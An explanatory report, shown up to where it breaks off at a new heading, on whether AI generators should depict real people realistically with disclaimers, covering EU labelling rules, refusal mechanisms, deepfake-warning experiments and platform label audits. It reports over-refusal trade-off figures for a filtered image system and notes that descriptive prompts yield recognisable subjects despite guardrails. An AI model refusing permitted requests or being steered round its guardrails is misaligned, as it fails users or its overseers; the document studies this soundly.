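# Should AI systems refuse to depict real people realistically, even with a disclaimer?

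## What is being depicted, and what is a disclaimer meant to do?

Generative AI systems produce images, video and speech from a written request, sometimes accompanied by a photograph or voice sample. Many can produce a recording in which a real person appears to do or say something they never did, commonly called a deepfake. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025), a review of 22 studies of how deepfakes affect the people who watch them, dates the first recorded case to 2017. People have used the same techniques to translate educational films and recreate historical figures in museums, but also to defame others and put their faces into pornography.

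Some companies that run AI systems refuse requests to depict real people, some ask for the person's permission, and some will make the depiction if it carries a disclaimer, a notice that it is not authentic. Disclaimers appeal as a middle course partly because they are easy to add. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) describes labelling as a compromise between freedom of expression and protection against deception. The dispute is over whether a disclaimer should change which requests a system fulfils.

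### Realistic depictions and their neighbours

A realistic depiction is an image, video or voice recording that a reasonable viewer or listener could take for an authentic record of a person. An identifiable person is a real individual, living or dead, whom an audience can recognise from the face, voice, name or context. A likeness is that person's recognisable appearance or voice. A deepfake is a realistic AI-made or AI-altered depiction of a real person doing or saying something they did not do or say. The term applies whatever the maker's purpose. Pawelec (2022), in *Deepfakes and Democracy (Theory)*, uses it for both benign and harmful applications, and for bodies and voices as well as faces.

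The European Union's AI Act has its own definition of a deepfake because it requires businesses and other professional users to label them. That requirement has applied since 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). Under the guidelines, a clip can count as a deepfake if children or elderly people will foreseeably see it and take it for real, even if most adults would see through it. "Reasonable viewer" is therefore a looser standard than it sounds, and two people can apply it to the same clip and disagree.

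A caricature falls outside the definition when it redraws or exaggerates a person so plainly that nobody would mistake it for footage. The Commission also excludes an AI-made cartoon of a historical event. A harder case is a cartoon president who speaks in a clone of the real president's voice. The drawing would fool nobody, but someone who heard only the soundtrack could take it for a recording. The Commission counts a podcast with its presenters' cloned voices as a deepfake.

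Pictures of invented people are also outside the scope, since they show nobody identifiable. The Commission includes them if they are realistic, reasoning that anything that could plausibly exist can mislead. A borderline case is a request that names no one but still produces a recognisable face. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) gave fourteen image generators 1,809 prompts about celebrities, fictional characters and company logos. Two-thirds of the prompts described the subject without naming it, and these still produced something recognisable 27 to 28% of the time on average. The rate for real faces is probably lower, because celebrities appeared less often than characters or logos across the whole test. It is also uncertain, because the automated detector that scored the pictures was only 68% accurate on a separate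 set of images.

Plain text about a person, such as a false news story, makes a claim without offering an apparent recording as proof. A fabricated screenshot of a text message is a borderline case because it is an image that readers could take for a record of what the named sender wrote, but it contains no face or voice.

### Where a refusal can happen

When a chatbot declines to draw a senator, the user sees only the refusal, which could have come from any of several mechanisms. One mechanism is training, in which developers teach chat and voice models to turn down certain requests. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), for example, describes this kind of safety training for a voice model.

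Filters are separate pieces of software around the generator. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, published in September 2026, a language model first checks the request against company policy and can refuse it before image generation starts. A second model then checks the text together with any picture the user has uploaded, and can stop the process there. The same model also checks the finished image before the user sees it. The check on uploads matters most for private individuals, because a generator can usually depict them only from a photograph the user supplies.

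OpenAI (2025) found that combining these mechanisms made an earlier image generator slightly safer but also more likely to refuse acceptable requests. The test used thousands of synthetic conversations covering many kinds of forbidden image. With filters alone, the system scored 0.969 for avoiding unsafe output and 0.899 for avoiding needless refusals. Adding the chat model's own refusals raised the first score to 0.975 and lowered the second to 0.830.

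Product rules, by contrast, govern who may use a feature and on what terms. Some rely on the user's word. In Sora, OpenAI's former video app, users could animate a photograph of someone only after attesting that the person had consented, as Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* (2026) describes.

Anyone can avoid all of these checks by downloading an open-weight model, whose trained parameters are freely available, and running it on their own computer. The three open-weight models that Hoag and colleagues ran locally refused no prompts. All eleven commercial systems refused some, from about 1% for Stability AI's models to about 50% for one of Amazon's.

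The last place a refusal can happen is the platform where somebody posts the result. Its moderators face a different decision, because the file already exists and they rarely know what its maker asked for or why. Large platforms in the EU must file a statement of reasons when they restrict content, and Sekwenz counted about 153 million such statements under the heading "Synthetic Media" between September 2023 and April 2026. About 130 million were for removals, 19 million were for demotions, which make a post harder to find, and only 1.4 million were for labels. The heading describes the type of content, so platforms may have removed much of it for reasons unrelated to AI, and they may also apply labels without filing a statement. Still, the figures give little support to the idea that labelling is platforms' main response.

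### Kinds of disclaimer, and who sees them

Here, "disclaimer" means any statement or mark from which people can learn that a depiction is not authentic. Different kinds of disclaimer reach quite different audiences.

| Kind | Typical form | Who sees or hears it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible label | "AI-generated" on or beside the depiction; a spoken notice in audio | Anyone who meets the depiction with the label still in place |
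| Warning before viewing | A screen to click through, or an opening announcement | People who start at the beginning |
| Watermark | A logo across the picture, or a hidden signal in the pixels or sound | Every viewer if it is visible; only detection software if it is hidden |
| Provenance metadata | A signed record of how the file was made, stored with it | People and platforms with software that reads the record |
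| Surrounding context | A satirical website, a parody account, a caption | People who meet the depiction in its original setting |

OpenAI's image generator attaches two marks that an ordinary viewer does not notice: metadata in the industry's C2PA format, and SynthID, an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. The company added SynthID to its synthetic speech in July 2026 and offers a public tool that detects it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). These marks help journalists who check files and platforms that scan uploads, but they don't inform someone scrolling through a feed unless the app displays a visible label. For that reason, the European Commission does not let professional users rely on machine-readable marks to meet their labelling duty. People must be able to perceive the disclosure without special tools, and a notice at the start of a video is not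 enough if viewers are likely to join partway through. For audio, the EU's voluntary code of practice provides for spoken disclaimers, according to Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026).

Platforms also word their labels differently. Meta uses "AI Info", TikTok "AI-generated" and YouTube "Altered or synthetic content", according to *More Human or More AI?* (2026), a paper on disclosure in journalism. It distinguishes labels that explain how something was made from labels that warn about its possible effects. The distinction matters for depictions of real people because "AI-generated" accurately describes both a faithful reconstruction of a speech the mayor gave and a depiction of one the mayor never gave. A viewer who wants to know whether the event took place needs a statement such as "this did not happen", which few platforms'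 standard labels include.

Context is the least formal kind of disclaimer, and satirists have long depended on it. *From Principles to Practices* (2024), which draws on eleven case studies from the non-profit Partnership on AI, argues that context alone is not enough. It recommends disclosure by default even for artistic uses, in a form that leaves the work intact.

### Three jobs for a disclaimer

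Most discussion of disclaimers assumes that they are meant to prevent false belief, so that a viewer who reads the label will not conclude that the event took place. European law treats labels this way. The European Commission says the labelling duty is meant to reduce impersonation, deception, misinformation, manipulation and fraud, and that a label does not make an otherwise unlawful deepfake lawful. Viewers can also wrongly doubt an authentic recording when the person caught on it dismisses it as a fake. Researchers call the benefit to that person the liar's dividend.

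A disclaimer's second purpose is to protect the reputation of the person shown. This is difficult because a viewer can know that a video is fake and still think a little worse of the person in it. Psychologists call the general pattern the continued influence effect, in which false information goes on affecting people's judgement after they have learned that it is false. Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports an experiment in which this happened with labelled deepfakes.

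The third job is to protect the person depicted from distress, or from losing control over their own face and voice. A label informs viewers, but the person depicted already knows that the event did not happen. Ching and colleagues note that deepfake pornography can humiliate people and damage their reputations even when everyone knows the video is inauthentic. Pawelec similarly distinguishes deepfakes that spread disinformation from pornographic or otherwise demeaning ones, which she classes as hate speech because they drive people, especially women, out of public life. A disclaimer addresses disinformation far more directly than degradation.

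### Four candidate rules

A company could adopt a blanket refusal, so that its system never depicts an identifiable person realistically, whatever the purpose or label. The system then only has to determine whether the person is real and the style realistic. Google took a step in this direction by designing its video generator Veo 3 to avoid the likenesses of celebrities and historical figures, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI tightens guardrails around celebrity deepfakes after pressure from Bryan Cranston* (2025). The rule is simple to state, but it blocks harmless requests along with harmful ones.

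Under a consent rule, the system depicts a person realistically only with that person's permission, so the system, or the company behind it, needs some way to verify that permission. The idea has roots in existing law. In the United States, the right of publicity protects people against unauthorised commercial use of their name, likeness or voice, as Wiley Rein's *Is This Real?* (2026) explains, and several bills would extend protection to "digital replicas".

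Under a content rule, an AI system refuses certain kinds of depiction, such as sexual or fraudulent ones, and allows the rest. OpenAI moved towards this approach in March 2025. Joanne Jang, who then led its work on model behaviour, wrote in *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities* that the company would replace blanket refusals in sensitive areas with more precise ones aimed at real-world harm. Refusing this precisely requires interpreting what a scene means, which a filter has to do in seconds.

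The label rule permits the depiction if it carries a disclaimer. It gives users the most freedom and is the easiest rule for the system to follow, since the system can add the disclaimer itself. How much it protects anyone depends on how well disclaimers do the three jobs. A company can also combine rules, for instance by requiring consent for private individuals and applying a content rule to politicians.

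### One request under each rule

Suppose a user asks for a realistic video of a named mayor taking a bribe, with the caption "AI-generated parody". A system that refuses all realistic depictions of real people would refuse this request regardless of the caption, and would also refuse to show the mayor opening a library.

A consent rule gives the same answer, because few mayors would agree to the scene. The answer would be different if the mayor had commissioned the clip for an anti-corruption campaign. The caption again does not affect the decision.

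Under a content rule, the outcome depends on how the company defines its categories. The video accuses a real official of a crime, and OpenAI's test set for Images 2.5 lists "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" among the outputs its safeguards should catch. A company that makes an exception for political satire might allow it. In that case, the caption is weak evidence of the user's purpose, because someone who wanted to smear the mayor could type the same three words.

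A label rule allows the video, but the company still has to decide what counts as a label. A caption in the user's post is lost when someone downloads the clip and sends it on, while a notice inside the frame stays unless someone crops it out. Even if the notice stays, voters who read it may still trust the mayor less, and the mayor may have a complaint that doesn't depend on what voters believe.

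EU law allows a less intrusive disclosure for satire, but the European Commission reserves it for works whose satirical nature is evident to the audience. The Commission considers such things as exaggeration, the place of publication and what viewers expect there. Grainy footage of the mayor accepting an envelope in a car park has none of these features, so only the caption "parody" marks it as satire. If the footage instead showed the mayor accepting a wheelbarrow of banknotes on the steps of the town hall, viewers could recognise the joke without reading anything.

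## Does telling viewers that a video is fake protect the reputation of the person in it?

Viewers who see a labelled fake may think better of the person in it than viewers who see it without a label, but still think worse of that person than people who never saw the video. A company deciding whether to label a depiction or refuse to make it needs to know how a labelled video compares with no video at all. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) point out in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* that earlier experiments on deepfake warnings could not show this, because they compared warned viewers only with unwarned viewers of the same clip.

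### A confession with a warning in front of it

Clark and Lewandowsky ran three experiments, registering their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. In the first two, American participants watched 60 seconds of what appeared to be hidden-camera footage from a bar, in which John Carter, a fictional local government official, admits taking a bribe. An actor played Carter in a genuine recording, and the researchers made the deepfake from it by swapping in another actor's face. A control group saw the genuine recording with slot-machine noise covering the incriminating words.

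Before watching the deepfake, some participants read a specific warning that "this video has been identified and flagged as a deepfake video", followed by a short explanation of what deepfakes are. Everyone then answered the question "Do you think John Carter is guilty of a crime?" on a scale from −3 ("definitely not") through 0 ("impossible to say") to +3 ("definitely yes"). Zero is the reasonable answer for someone with no usable evidence. Participants also rated whether the video was a deepfake and explained both ratings in their own words. The explanations let the researchers count how many people judged Carter guilty because of what they had seen in the video.

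In Experiment 1, the 75 people who saw the deepfake after the specific warning gave Carter a mean guilt rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 for the 100 people in the control group. In the warned group, 53% judged him guilty and cited the video, compared with 12% of the control group. Only ten of the 75 gave the warning as their sole reason for withholding a guilty verdict. The warned group also rated Carter less suitable for public office than the control group did. These results show that the deepfake still had some influence on people who had been warned, but they don't show how much the warning helped, because nobody saw the deepfake without one.

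Experiment 2 filled that gap with 275 participants in seven groups. Some watched the deepfake and others the genuine recording. Viewers of each video got no warning, the specific warning or a generic one ("Please be aware of the existence of deepfake videos"). The table gives each group's mean guilt rating and, in brackets, the share who judged Carter guilty based on the video.

| What participants watched | No warning | Generic warning | Specific warning |
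|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 2.14 (86.5%) | 0.73 (62.5%) | 0.62 (47.1%) |
| Genuine recording | 2.18 (89.7%) | 1.49 (82.1%) | 1.29 (65.8%) |
| Control version, with the confession inaudible | −0.29 (10.4%) | – | – |

Without a warning, the deepfake was as damaging as the genuine confession. The specific warning reduced the damage considerably, but viewers who received it still leaned towards a guilty verdict, while the control group leaned slightly against one.

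The generic warning lowered guilt ratings for the deepfake almost as much as the specific warning did, but it did not make viewers significantly more likely to say that the video was a deepfake. It also lowered guilt ratings for the genuine confession. Much of a warning's effect may therefore come from making viewers more cautious about video in general. That caution also applies to authentic recordings and helps anyone who wants to dismiss one. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against generic warnings for this reason.

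For Experiment 3, the researchers changed the person, the offence and the technology. In a two-minute deepfake, Amelia Palmer, a fictional vegan influencer, confesses to her followers that someone saw her eating meat. Generative software produced the video after training on a single three-minute recording of the actor. Among the 223 British participants, 87.5% of those who saw the deepfake without a warning judged Palmer guilty because of it, compared with 56.0% of those who read the specific warning. The experiment had no control group, so nobody knows how many people would have suspected Palmer of eating meat if they hadn't seen the deepfake.

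### How much of the effect did the warning remove?

Experiment 2 has all three groups needed to estimate roughly how much of the deepfake's effect the warning removed. Without a warning, the deepfake raised the mean guilt rating by 2.14 − (−0.29) = 2.43 points over the control group. With the specific warning, it raised the rating by 0.62 − (−0.29) = 0.91 points. The warning therefore removed 1.52 of the 2.43 points, or about 63% of the effect.

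The share of people who judged Carter guilty from the video gives a lower figure. That share was 10.4% in the control group, 86.5% in the unwarned group and 47.1% in the warned group. The unwarned group was therefore 76.1 percentage points above the control group, and the warned group was 36.7 points above it. The warning removed 39.4 of the 76.1 points, or about 52%. The two figures differ partly because the mean also reflects how sure people were. Someone who moves from "definitely yes" to "maybe yes" lowers the mean but still counts as judging Carter guilty.

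Both figures are imprecise because the groups were small. Thirty-seven people saw the deepfake without a warning, 34 saw it with the specific warning, and 48 saw the control version. Sixteen of the 34 warned viewers judged Carter guilty from the video. With three fewer guilty judgments in that group, the 52% figure would have been 63%, and with three more it would have been 40%.

The mean is also uncertain, because the reported test statistics give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.2 to 1.6 points on the guilt scale for the effect that remained after the warning. Even if the effect without a warning was exactly 2.43 points, the warning could have removed anywhere from a third to nine-tenths of it. The experiment is much stronger evidence that the warning removed some of the effect, but probably not all of it, than it is for any particular percentage.

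### Did viewers simply disbelieve the warning?

A leftover effect would be unsurprising if it came only from people who didn't believe the warning, and many people didn't. After the specific warning, 52 of 75 people in Experiment 1 thought the video was a deepfake, as did 28 of 34 in Experiment 2 and 30 of 50 in Experiment 3. The rest were unsure or thought it was real.

Clark and Lewandowsky therefore repeated the analysis using only people who said the video was fake. In Experiment 1, the mean guilt rating was unchanged at 0.87, and 28 of the 52 people relied on the video to conclude that Carter was guilty. In Experiment 2, they pooled the 47 people who had seen either warning and thought the deepfake was fake. The mean for this group was 0.43, compared with −0.29 in the control group, and 21 of the 47 relied on the video. In Experiment 3, the mean among the 30 who thought the video was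 fake was 0.67, and half of them relied on the video. Distrust of the warning may explain some of the remaining effect in Experiments 2 and 3, but it can't easily explain all of it.

In this analysis, the researchers grouped "maybe yes" with "probably" and "definitely", so some of the people counted as knowing the video was fake only suspected it. Someone who thinks a confession may be fake still has some reason to suspect the person who confessed. Analysing only the people who were certain would be a better test, though with groups of this size it might leave very few people.

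The written explanations also suggest that viewers relied more on what they saw in the video than on the warning. Of the 30 people in Experiment 3 who saw the warning and said the deepfake was fake, 24 cited something in the video itself, such as a visual defect, and only six mentioned the warning. This is a bad sign for warnings, because the defects will disappear as generators improve, and viewers will then have only the warning to rely on.

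### An accusation from a fake witness

Two much larger experiments, reported in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026), support the same conclusion. Each recruited 1,250 people in the UK. Clark and Lewandowsky were on the team, so this is not an independent replication, but the experiments used a different scenario.

Participants read a briefing about a fictional hit-and-run crash, in which a local politician called Christian Whittaker comments on how dangerous the road is. Most then watched a deepfake podcast clip in which a woman says she saw Whittaker driving the car. The control group read only the briefing. Half of the viewers first saw a notice, for at least five seconds, that someone had flagged the clip as a deepfake and that "the content is likely to be false". In both experiments the warning lowered ratings of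 Whittaker's guilt, but warned viewers still rated him significantly guiltier than the control group did.

The scoring in the first experiment probably exaggerated the leftover effect. Half of the guilt score came from written answers about the crash. An answer that did not mention Whittaker scored −3, the minimum, while one that mentioned the accusation but expressed doubt scored 0. A warned participant who wrote that there was an unconfirmed claim about Whittaker would therefore look more influenced than a control participant who had never heard the claim, though neither was mistaken. The effect remained in the second experiment, which left out the written answers, so the scoring was not the whole cause.

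The team also tried to make the warning more effective by making the witness less believable. In the first experiment, they gave the woman either a British or an Indian accent, because earlier research had found that listeners tend to trust foreign-accented speakers less. But viewers found the Indian-accented version slightly more convincing. Spearing and colleagues suspect that British listeners noticed flaws in the synthetic British voice that they missed in the less familiar accent.

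In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the woman either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. This introduction accounted for more of the variation in guilt ratings than the deepfake warning did (a partial eta squared of 0.103, against 0.060 for the warning). That is strange if viewers took the warning seriously, because the woman's criminal record has no bearing on whether words she never spoke are true. Together, the warning and the unflattering introduction removed only about half of the effect the video had when the woman seemed credible and no warning appeared.

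Whittaker never appears on screen. The woman who accuses him could be entirely invented, in which case a system that refuses only to depict identifiable people would have no reason to block the video. Such a refusal might protect a person's reputation from videos that use their own face and voice, but not from videos in which someone else accuses them.

### Politicians with reputations to lose

John Carter and Christian Whittaker are fictional, and participants knew only what the researchers told them about the pair. Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) used real politicians in *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*. According to Petrova, the team recruited more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands in 2021 and surveyed them three times within a week. American participants saw either a genuine political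 speech or a doctored video in which Nancy Pelosi, then the leading Democrat in the House of Representatives, seemed to sympathise with the rioters who stormed the Capitol. The Dutch deepfake showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

Most participants in both countries were not fooled. They rated the deepfakes as far less believable than the genuine speeches, but still thought less of Pelosi and Buma after watching the deepfakes. Straight after the video, some participants read a news-style fact-check that refuted its claims point by point. This made them even less likely to believe the footage, but it did not repair the politician's reputation. General advice about spotting false news, given before the video, had almost no effect.

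Ratings fell most among the politician's existing supporters, though one might expect them to be the most likely to dismiss a hostile fake. Opponents' ratings barely moved, mostly because they were already very low. Losing supporters harms a candidate more than a further drop among opponents would.

The damage had largely faded by the end of the week. This is the study's most reassuring result, but participants saw the video only once or twice, in a survey. The American participants who saw it twice thought worse of Pelosi than those who saw it once, so a clip that keeps appearing in someone's feed may do more lasting harm. Even damage that fades within a week could matter if the deepfake appears just before people vote.

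Other experiments with real politicians also found that a deepfake can harm the person in it even when viewers doubt it, although these experiments did not test a label. Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025), in *Beyond Credibility*, showed 802 people in Austria different versions of a post about Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Participants rated the deepfake low in credibility, but it still left them with a false belief about von der Leyen and a worse opinion of her. *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024), an earlier experiment by some of the team behind the Pelosi study, tested deepfakes of a prominent Democrat on 1,187 American and Dutch participants. They found the implausible deepfakes less credible than the plausible ones, but the implausible versions did more damage to the politician.

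### Corrections that worked

Other researchers have had much better results with corrections. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, tested fake videos that implicated an innocent politician in a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal. The 2,085 participants did not all see the same message, so the findings depend less on the quirks of a single clip than Clark and Lewandowsky's do. The fake videos, whether sophisticated or crude, worsened people's attitudes and emotions and reduced their intention to vote for the politician. A journalistic fact-check substantially reduced the damage to both attitudes and voting intentions, and in some cases eliminated it. The Pelosi and Buma fact-checks had changed what people believed without improving the politician's reputation.

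An Irish study raises doubts about how much the video itself contributes to the damage. Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025), in *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, asked a first-year undergraduate to make political deepfakes with easily available online tools, and compared them with text and synthetic audio about the same invented scandals. Among 443 participants, the deepfakes produced false memories of the scandals and in some cases lowered stated intention to vote for the politician by up to 20%, but they were not consistently more effective than plain text. Hedrih (2025), in *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters*, reports that the damage depended heavily on the story. Fakes about Simon Harris, now deputy prime minister, made participants less willing to vote for him, while fakes about the opposition leader Mary Lou McDonald had no such effect.

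If a written lie does as much harm as a filmed one, a company may prevent little harm by refusing to make the video, because most of the harm comes from the accusation, which anyone can type. But text-only fakes did no comparable damage in Dan's experiment, which contradicts the Irish results. Ching and colleagues found only six studies that compared deepfakes with older forms of misinformation, and the results of those studies conflicted. The Irish false-memory figures also suggest that the quality of the fake matters. According to Hedrih, 6% of participants "remembered" the invented event after reading about it, 14% after an ordinary audio or video fake, and 25% after a better video made with a paid service.

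The Irish team also followed up with 300 participants after telling them the truth, and found no lasting measurable change in their beliefs or memories. But the team had made the fake itself and explained to participants that it had invented the story. Few viewers outside a laboratory receive a correction that complete.

Viewers can also remember labels. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), 204 people watched videos of Joe Biden with labels identifying his statements as real or deepfaked. They later correctly identified 93.8% of the deepfakes and 84.2% of the genuine videos. This is strong evidence that people can remember a label, but it doesn't show whether the deepfakes made them think worse of Biden. The Pelosi results suggest that remembering a label doesn't guarantee that a viewer's opinion of the person is unaffected.

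A disclaimer may even turn viewers against whoever made the video. Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* describes an experiment on AI disclaimers in which people who watched attack ads were more likely to criticise the candidate who sponsored the ad than the candidate it attacked. The candidates were fictional, however. Viewers also need a sponsor to blame, and anonymous clips, unlike most election ads, don't have one.

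### What could reconcile the results

The experiments told viewers at different times that the video was fake, but timing alone does not explain their different results. Clark and Lewandowsky put their warning before the video and removed roughly half to two-thirds of its effect. Hameleers and colleagues put their fact-check immediately after the video and removed none of the reputational damage. The Irish debriefing also came afterwards, and a follow-up a week later detected no remaining damage. Some of that damage may have faded without the debriefing, since the damage to Pelosi and Buma largely disappeared over a similar period. None of these experiments gave the same correction for the same video at different points, which would be needed to isolate the effect of timing.

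The detail of the correction probably matters too. Viewers who are warned that a video is a deepfake still don't know whether Carter took a bribe, and the standard "AI-generated" label gives them even less information. A fact-check can add that the politician didn't do what the video shows, which may be why Dan's worked so well. But detail isn't enough, because the fact-check on Pelosi and Buma addressed each false claim and still didn't help them.

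Plausibility is a better candidate. A correction changes what people believe, so it can undo only the damage that depends on belief. A corruption scandal is believable, and viewers who learn that it is false lose their main reason for thinking badly of the politician. Hardly anyone believed that Pelosi had sided with the rioters, even before the fact-check. The video had harmed her reputation without being widely believed, so a fact-check was unlikely to undo the harm. This explanation fits the finding that implausible deepfakes are less credible but more damaging. It is still a conjecture, since none of these researchers tested the same fact-check on plausible and implausible versions of a video.

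The results also depend on what the researchers measured. Labels tend to change people's opinion of the material more than their opinion of its subject, including in experiments with written text. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, gave 3,861 British adults a news article about universal basic income. Adding a notice that ChatGPT had written the article lowered its perceived accuracy by 0.16 on a five-point scale but had no detectable effect on support for the policy. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), some participants saw a label naming an AI model or a human expert as the author of a message. Of these, 94.6% believed the label, but the labels did not affect how much the message changed their views.

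Those two results are weaker evidence against labels on deepfakes than they first appear. An argument for basic income can be just as good if ChatGPT wrote it, so a reader who ignores the label may be acting sensibly. But a confession on video is evidence only if the person made it. Viewers who learn that Carter never spoke those words should discard them, so their failure to do so is more troubling than a reader ignoring the label on an argument.

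### Why a known fake might still count against someone

Clark and Lewandowsky interpret their results as a case of the continued influence effect. Psychologists had documented it long before deepfakes, mostly by giving people a written account of an event and then retracting part of it. Similarly, jurors can be swayed by evidence that a judge has told them to disregard.

In one theory of the effect that Spearing and colleagues discuss, people build a mental model of what happened and dislike gaps in it. If Whittaker did not drive the car in the hit-and-run, the driver is unknown, and participants may keep the discredited accusation because nothing better has replaced it. This would explain why the warning fell short even though, as the researchers note, corrections often eliminate the influence of false information on people's general impressions of a person.

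The theory fits the hit-and-run much better than the bribe. If Carter's confession is fake, no event is left to explain, because the video was the only sign of a bribe. The same is true of Pelosi's speech. Gaps in a mental model therefore can't be the general reason that labelled deepfakes do damage. A version of the Whittaker experiment in which the police name another driver would show how much such gaps matter in the hit-and-run.

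Another possibility is that feelings about a person don't depend on beliefs about what the person did. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher who studies knowledge, suggests in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that seeing a public figure do something bad can leave negative emotions behind even when viewers recognise the footage as synthetic. The Pelosi and Buma results are the best evidence for this, because the researchers measured belief and reputation separately and the fact-check changed only belief. This explanation fits the Carter results less well, because participants were answering a factual question about guilt and many cited the confession as their reason. Some may have used the guilt scale to express dislike, but we can't tell from the ratings alone.

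Another possibility is that participants in the Carter and Palmer experiments were not making a mistake. They were judging a fictional person from a video that was fake within the fiction, and some may have lost track of whether the question was about the fiction or the fake video within it. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they cannot rule this out, though they saw no sign of such confusion in the written answers. They also argue that people routinely judge film characters guilty of crimes while knowing that the film is fiction. This comparison seems to support the rival explanation more than theirs. Someone who says that Macbeth is guilty of murder has not formed a false belief about anyone, and a participant who answered in the same way would be scored as "influenced" even though the answer posed no danger to a real official's reputation.

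The experiments with Pelosi and Buma avoid this problem because both had real reputations and participants already had opinions of them. They show that a deepfake can lower people's opinion of a real person even after a correction. They can't confirm the more striking claim from the Carter experiments, that people continue to treat a fake confession as evidence of guilt. To test that claim, researchers would need to show people a labelled fake of a real person committing a believable offence and then ask whether it happened, which is difficult to do ethically.

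Ching and colleagues describe a further risk, a "sleeper effect", in which people remember a message after they have forgotten the reason to discount it, so its influence grows with time. Experiments lasting a few minutes cannot detect this, and none of the 22 studies in their review followed participants beyond the session in which they saw the deepfake. The damage to Pelosi and Buma shrank over five days, which is some evidence against a sleeper effect, at least for a video that most viewers had disbelieved from the start. A harder test would be a believable clip whose label viewers had half forgotten a month later.

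## Do labels stay attached, and do people notice them?

Clark and Lewandowsky showed their warnings before the video began, so participants could hardly miss them. Labels on social media are much easier to miss, because someone scrolling sees one only if the file still carries some sign of its origin, the platform checks for that sign, and the app displays the label somewhere obvious.

### From the generator to the feed

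Suppose a company lets its system make the video of the mayor taking a bribe, but only with a disclaimer. The system might add a visible notice, a hidden watermark and provenance metadata in the format set by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Google, Meta and Microsoft. The metadata records which tool made the file and how it was later edited, and a cryptographic signature lets software detect tampering with that record. A file without a record may be real or AI-generated, since most authentic recordings don't have one either.

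All three marks should still be there when the user downloads the clip. Cropping it may remove the visible notice. A hidden watermark extends across the picture, so it is more likely to survive cropping and compression, although enough editing can make it unreadable. Metadata is more fragile because it is stored alongside the picture, not in it. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, point out that a screenshot doesn't contain the original's metadata, and that platforms that don't support the standard may discard it.

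Even platforms that read metadata often fail to keep it. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) uploaded 17 files from ten popular AI tools to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in September 2026, then downloaded the posts. Most of the original signals were gone. The ones that survived were those that OpenAI's and Google's verification tools can read, which include Google's hidden watermark, SynthID. This is encouraging for watermarks, but only four of the 17 files carried SynthID, and only one of those was a video.

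TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own AI label into the downloaded file. So if somebody saves the mayor video from another platform and reposts it, the next platform may have no metadata to read, even if the first one displayed a label.

The platform also has to look for the right kind of signal. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a study of platforms' policies, found that nine platforms rely on signals embedded when the content was made, but platforms don't all read the same signals. According to IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, Instagram in March 2026 seemed to read IPTC's own metadata tag but not C2PA, while LinkedIn did the reverse. Pinterest read both, but recognised OpenAI's version of C2PA and not Google's. Two videos that look identical could therefore be treated differently because they were made with different companies' tools.

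### How often platforms label AI-made posts

Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, tested five platforms in October 2025 with 516 posts containing AI-made images and videos. Only 169, about a third, received a correct label. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. In March 2026, Indicator repeated the test with more than 200 new files from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools, and every platform except Instagram had improved. The table compares those results with the results of the September uploads by Rijsbosch and colleagues.

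| Platform | Labelled in March 2026 | Labelled in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 82% (14 of 17) |
| LinkedIn | 67% | – |
| Pinterest | 67% | – |
| TikTok | About a third | 59% (10 of 17) |
| X | – | 41% (7 of 17) |
| YouTube | About half | 63% (5 of 8) |

Instagram probably does label a larger share of AI-generated files than before, but the size of the increase is uncertain because the two audits used different tools and the later one was small. In September, Instagram labelled every file tested from Google's, OpenAI's and xAI's generators. All of those files carried C2PA metadata, so Instagram may have started reading that format.

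Across the four platforms, 36 of the 59 September uploads (61%) received a label. These were easy cases because the researchers uploaded each file straight from the generator, and 15 of the 17 files contained machine-readable signals. A file that several people have cropped and reposted would probably be labeled less often.

Posts by ordinary users did worse. Rijsbosch and colleagues collected 10,722 posts in August 2026 and examined 500 of them by hand. Of the 500, 400 came from searches for terms such as "war", "politician" and "celebrity", and 43 of those met the EU's definition of a deepfake. Only 14 of the 43 (33%) carried a platform label. Even if we treat the 43 as a random sample, the true rate could be from about 20% to 48%. The typical deepfake in the study had 160,000 views.

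That rate covers invented people and events as well as real ones, so the rate for identifiable people could be higher or lower. The researchers also counted a post as AI-made only if they saw clear signs of it, and they acknowledge that they may have missed the most sophisticated fakes. Viewers most need labels on those fakes, but the study can't show how often those fakes are labeled.

### A fake Mia Goth with a blue tick

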